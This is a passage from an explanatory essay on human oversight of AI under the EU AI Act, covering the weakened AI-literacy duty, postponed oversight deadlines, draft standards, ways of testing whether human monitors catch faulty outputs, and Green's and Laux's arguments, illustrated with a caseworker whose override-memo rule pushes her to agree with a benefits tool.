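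Article 4 of the EU's AI Act applies to all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A law firm's guide, A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls this an obligation of means, which is a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a result. The EU said it made the change because the stricter duty burdened companies, particularly small ones.

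The change matters most to people like Maya. An ordinary coding agent is probably not a high-risk system, so Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to it. That would leave Article 4 as the only one of these provisions that concerns what she knows.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who sees that the first has confirmed a match may just agree. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are among the areas where a false match can do the most harm, but the two-person rule does not apply to them if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

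### When the rules apply

The 2026 amendments left the text of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but postponed them, so neither applies yet.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight of listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
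| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Some systems may never have to comply with the rules for high-risk systems. If a company starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027, the rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of the same model. Because a public authority uses Ines's tool, it has no permanent exemption, but if it is already in service, the city has until August 2030 to comply.

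The Commission can also limit Article 14 for some regulated products if other EU law already protects people equally well. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

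The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is a draft. The German standards body, DIN, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. DIN's table of contents lists clauses on several problems that Article 14 leaves out, including the time available to react, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, overload, and testing for automation bias. The draft also separates continuous monitoring from intervention after an alert and from review after the fact, and it has a clause on keeping reviewers independent of each other in biometric identification.

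The draft may help Ines's office less than her supplier, because BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN charges at least €105.20 for a copy, and the public has limited insight into how such standards are developed. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to address this lack of transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

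### Why compliance is hard to test

Even when the standard is finished, an inspector will have to decide whether a particular person can oversee a particular system in practice. Langer and colleagues compare two ways to assess this. The easier one is a checklist, with which an auditor confirms that someone has told the monitor about automation bias, that she has had training on the system's limitations, and that there is a stop button.

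A monitor can meet all these requirements and still miss most faults. The operator in Tempe had been trained, could take control by braking or turning the wheel, and worked under a rule against using phones. Companies may not even check whether their monitors meet the requirements. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organisational chart as evidence that they comply with Article 26(2).

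The alternative is an experiment in which monitors oversee the system for a set time. Researchers record whether the monitors detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary, and override the decisions that should be overridden. This measures what the Act is supposed to achieve, but it is expensive.

Suppose a regulator wants monitors to catch at least 80% of faulty outputs. It gives each monitor 20 faulty outputs, mixed with sound ones, and passes those who catch 16 or more. A monitor who catches 80% in the long run would fail this test 37% of the time through bad luck, while one who catches 60% would pass 5% of the time. With 100 faulty outputs and a pass mark of 72, the better monitor would pass about 98% of the time and the worse one about 1%.

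But if 1 output in 100 is faulty, as it might be in ordinary work, a test with 100 faults needs 10,000 outputs. Checking them at two minutes each would take one monitor 333 hours. If half the outputs were faulty, she could finish in less than seven hours, but people catch a larger share of faults when faults are common, so the test would overstate her ability. The regulator could spread the 10,000 outputs among ten monitors. It would then learn little about any one monitor, but it would learn how well the arrangement works on average, which may matter most to the public.

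The result may also not hold in another hospital or office, and it can go out of date when the supplier updates the system or new staff arrive. Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy together, so two inspectors could disagree about whether Ines was right to override a refusal. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation justifies it afterwards.

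They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. One sensible division would be for the provider to run a large experiment on each new design, since many deployers will use it. Each deployer could then plant a few known faults in its monitors' ordinary work, which would cost far less than a separate experiment and would test the monitors under their normal working conditions.

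### Green's argument against oversight requirements

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that they legitimise flawed systems. His reasoning can be set out in four premises:

1. Policies let governments use risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
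2. People cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them.
3. Oversight therefore leaves many of the algorithms' flaws in place.
4. The promise of oversight still makes the algorithms look safe, and lets agencies and suppliers shift blame onto the overseers.

The AI Act only partly fits the first premise, because it also requires providers to manage risks, check their data and meet accuracy standards. A provider can't comply by having a person monitor a system that fails these requirements.

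The second premise is well supported for ordinary working conditions but too strong as a general rule. Green relied mainly on studies of people who receive advice from algorithms, and later results for agents are similar. Anthropic's testers, for example, approved most of the dangerous commands. But in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners, which suggests performance depends heavily on who does the job.

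Whether poor oversight is better than none depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the benefit tool wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year, and the caseworkers catch 200 of these mistakes. If the city would have used the tool anyway, oversight has helped 200 people a year. But suppose the city council approved the tool only because caseworkers would check it. Otherwise, it would have kept the old system, in which caseworkers decided alone and wrongly refused 500 people a year. The promise of oversight has then led to 300 more wrong refusals a year.

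Green's fourth premise, that the second situation is common, has the least direct evidence. Nobody seems to have measured how many systems governments would have rejected without a promise of oversight. Some cases fit, such as a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings. The EU's Court of Justice was less easily reassured. In 2023, it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides.

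Green's argument is therefore a good reason not to accept an oversight requirement as proof that a system is safe. But removing the requirement might not make people safer, because a government might keep using the same systems with nobody checking them.

### Two proposals for better oversight

Green still wants algorithms to be supervised. Before using one, an agency would have to show that it is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under this proposal, Ines's city would have to test whether caseworkers catch the tool's mistakes.

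The legal scholar Johann Laux also accepts that overseers are unreliable, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he proposes treating them as democracies treat officials, by designing institutions on the assumption that people will fail. The table illustrates his six principles by applying them to Ines's office.

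| Principle | Possible application |
|---|---|
| Justification | Caseworkers give reasons for their decisions |
| Periodic mandates | Each caseworker oversees the tool for a limited term |
| Collective decisions | Two caseworkers decide difficult cases together |
| Limited powers | The manager who sets targets does not also judge overrides |
| Accountability and legal review | Applicants can challenge a decision before a court |
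| Transparency | The office publishes how often caseworkers override the tool |

Laux draws these principles from democratic theory, and no experiment has tested them together on people who oversee AI. Some could fail in practice. For example, two caseworkers may accept the same wrong recommendation because of automation bias. Green's and Laux's proposals are compatible because Green's addresses whether to use a system, while Laux's mostly addresses how to oversee it once it is in use.

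### A monitor who must justify every override

Now suppose Ines can accept the tool's recommendation with one click, but has to justify every override in a memo to her manager, which takes her 20 minutes. If 1 in 10 wrongly refused applicants appeals, and each appeal takes her three hours, then a wrong refusal adds an average of 18 minutes to her work. So even when she is certain that the tool has wrongly refused an applicant, who might lose her home as a result, Ines saves time on average by agreeing with it.

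Ines is competent, has formal authority to override the tool, and would pass most checklists. The office's records would show very few overrides, which her manager might take as a sign that the tool is accurate. If a newspaper later discovered the wrong refusals, it would find Ines's name on them.

The manager has a legitimate reason to look at overrides, because people can override a tool for bad reasons. In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

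The evidence Green demands would reveal the problem only if the city tested its caseworkers under realistic conditions. In a trial without memos or daily targets, Ines might correct most of the tool's mistakes. If her manager introduced the memos a year after the city approved the tool, no earlier test could have measured their effect. The city would therefore have to repeat the test whenever it changed the caseworkers' working conditions or the supplier changed the tool.

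The manager asks Ines for reasons only when Ines disagrees with the tool. This rule discourages disagreement, even though Laux's principle of justification might seem to support it. Suppose Ines decides 40 cases a day and would override the tool in two, and so spend 40 minutes writing memos. The office could instead ask her to explain two cases chosen at random each day, whichever way she decided. The memos would still take 40 minutes, but she would no longer save time by agreeing with the tool. A colleague with no stake in the office's targets could read the memos, in line with Laux's principle of limited powers.

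The manager would then see an override memo only about once every ten working days, so she would have to look for biased overrides in the office's records. Ines might still hesitate if she believed that her manager disliked overrides and decided promotions.

Article 26(2) would require the city to give Ines the necessary authority and support. A court could find that her office has given her neither, because it requires 20 minutes of work for each correction and none for agreeing. The article will not apply before December 2027, so no court has had to decide this yet.
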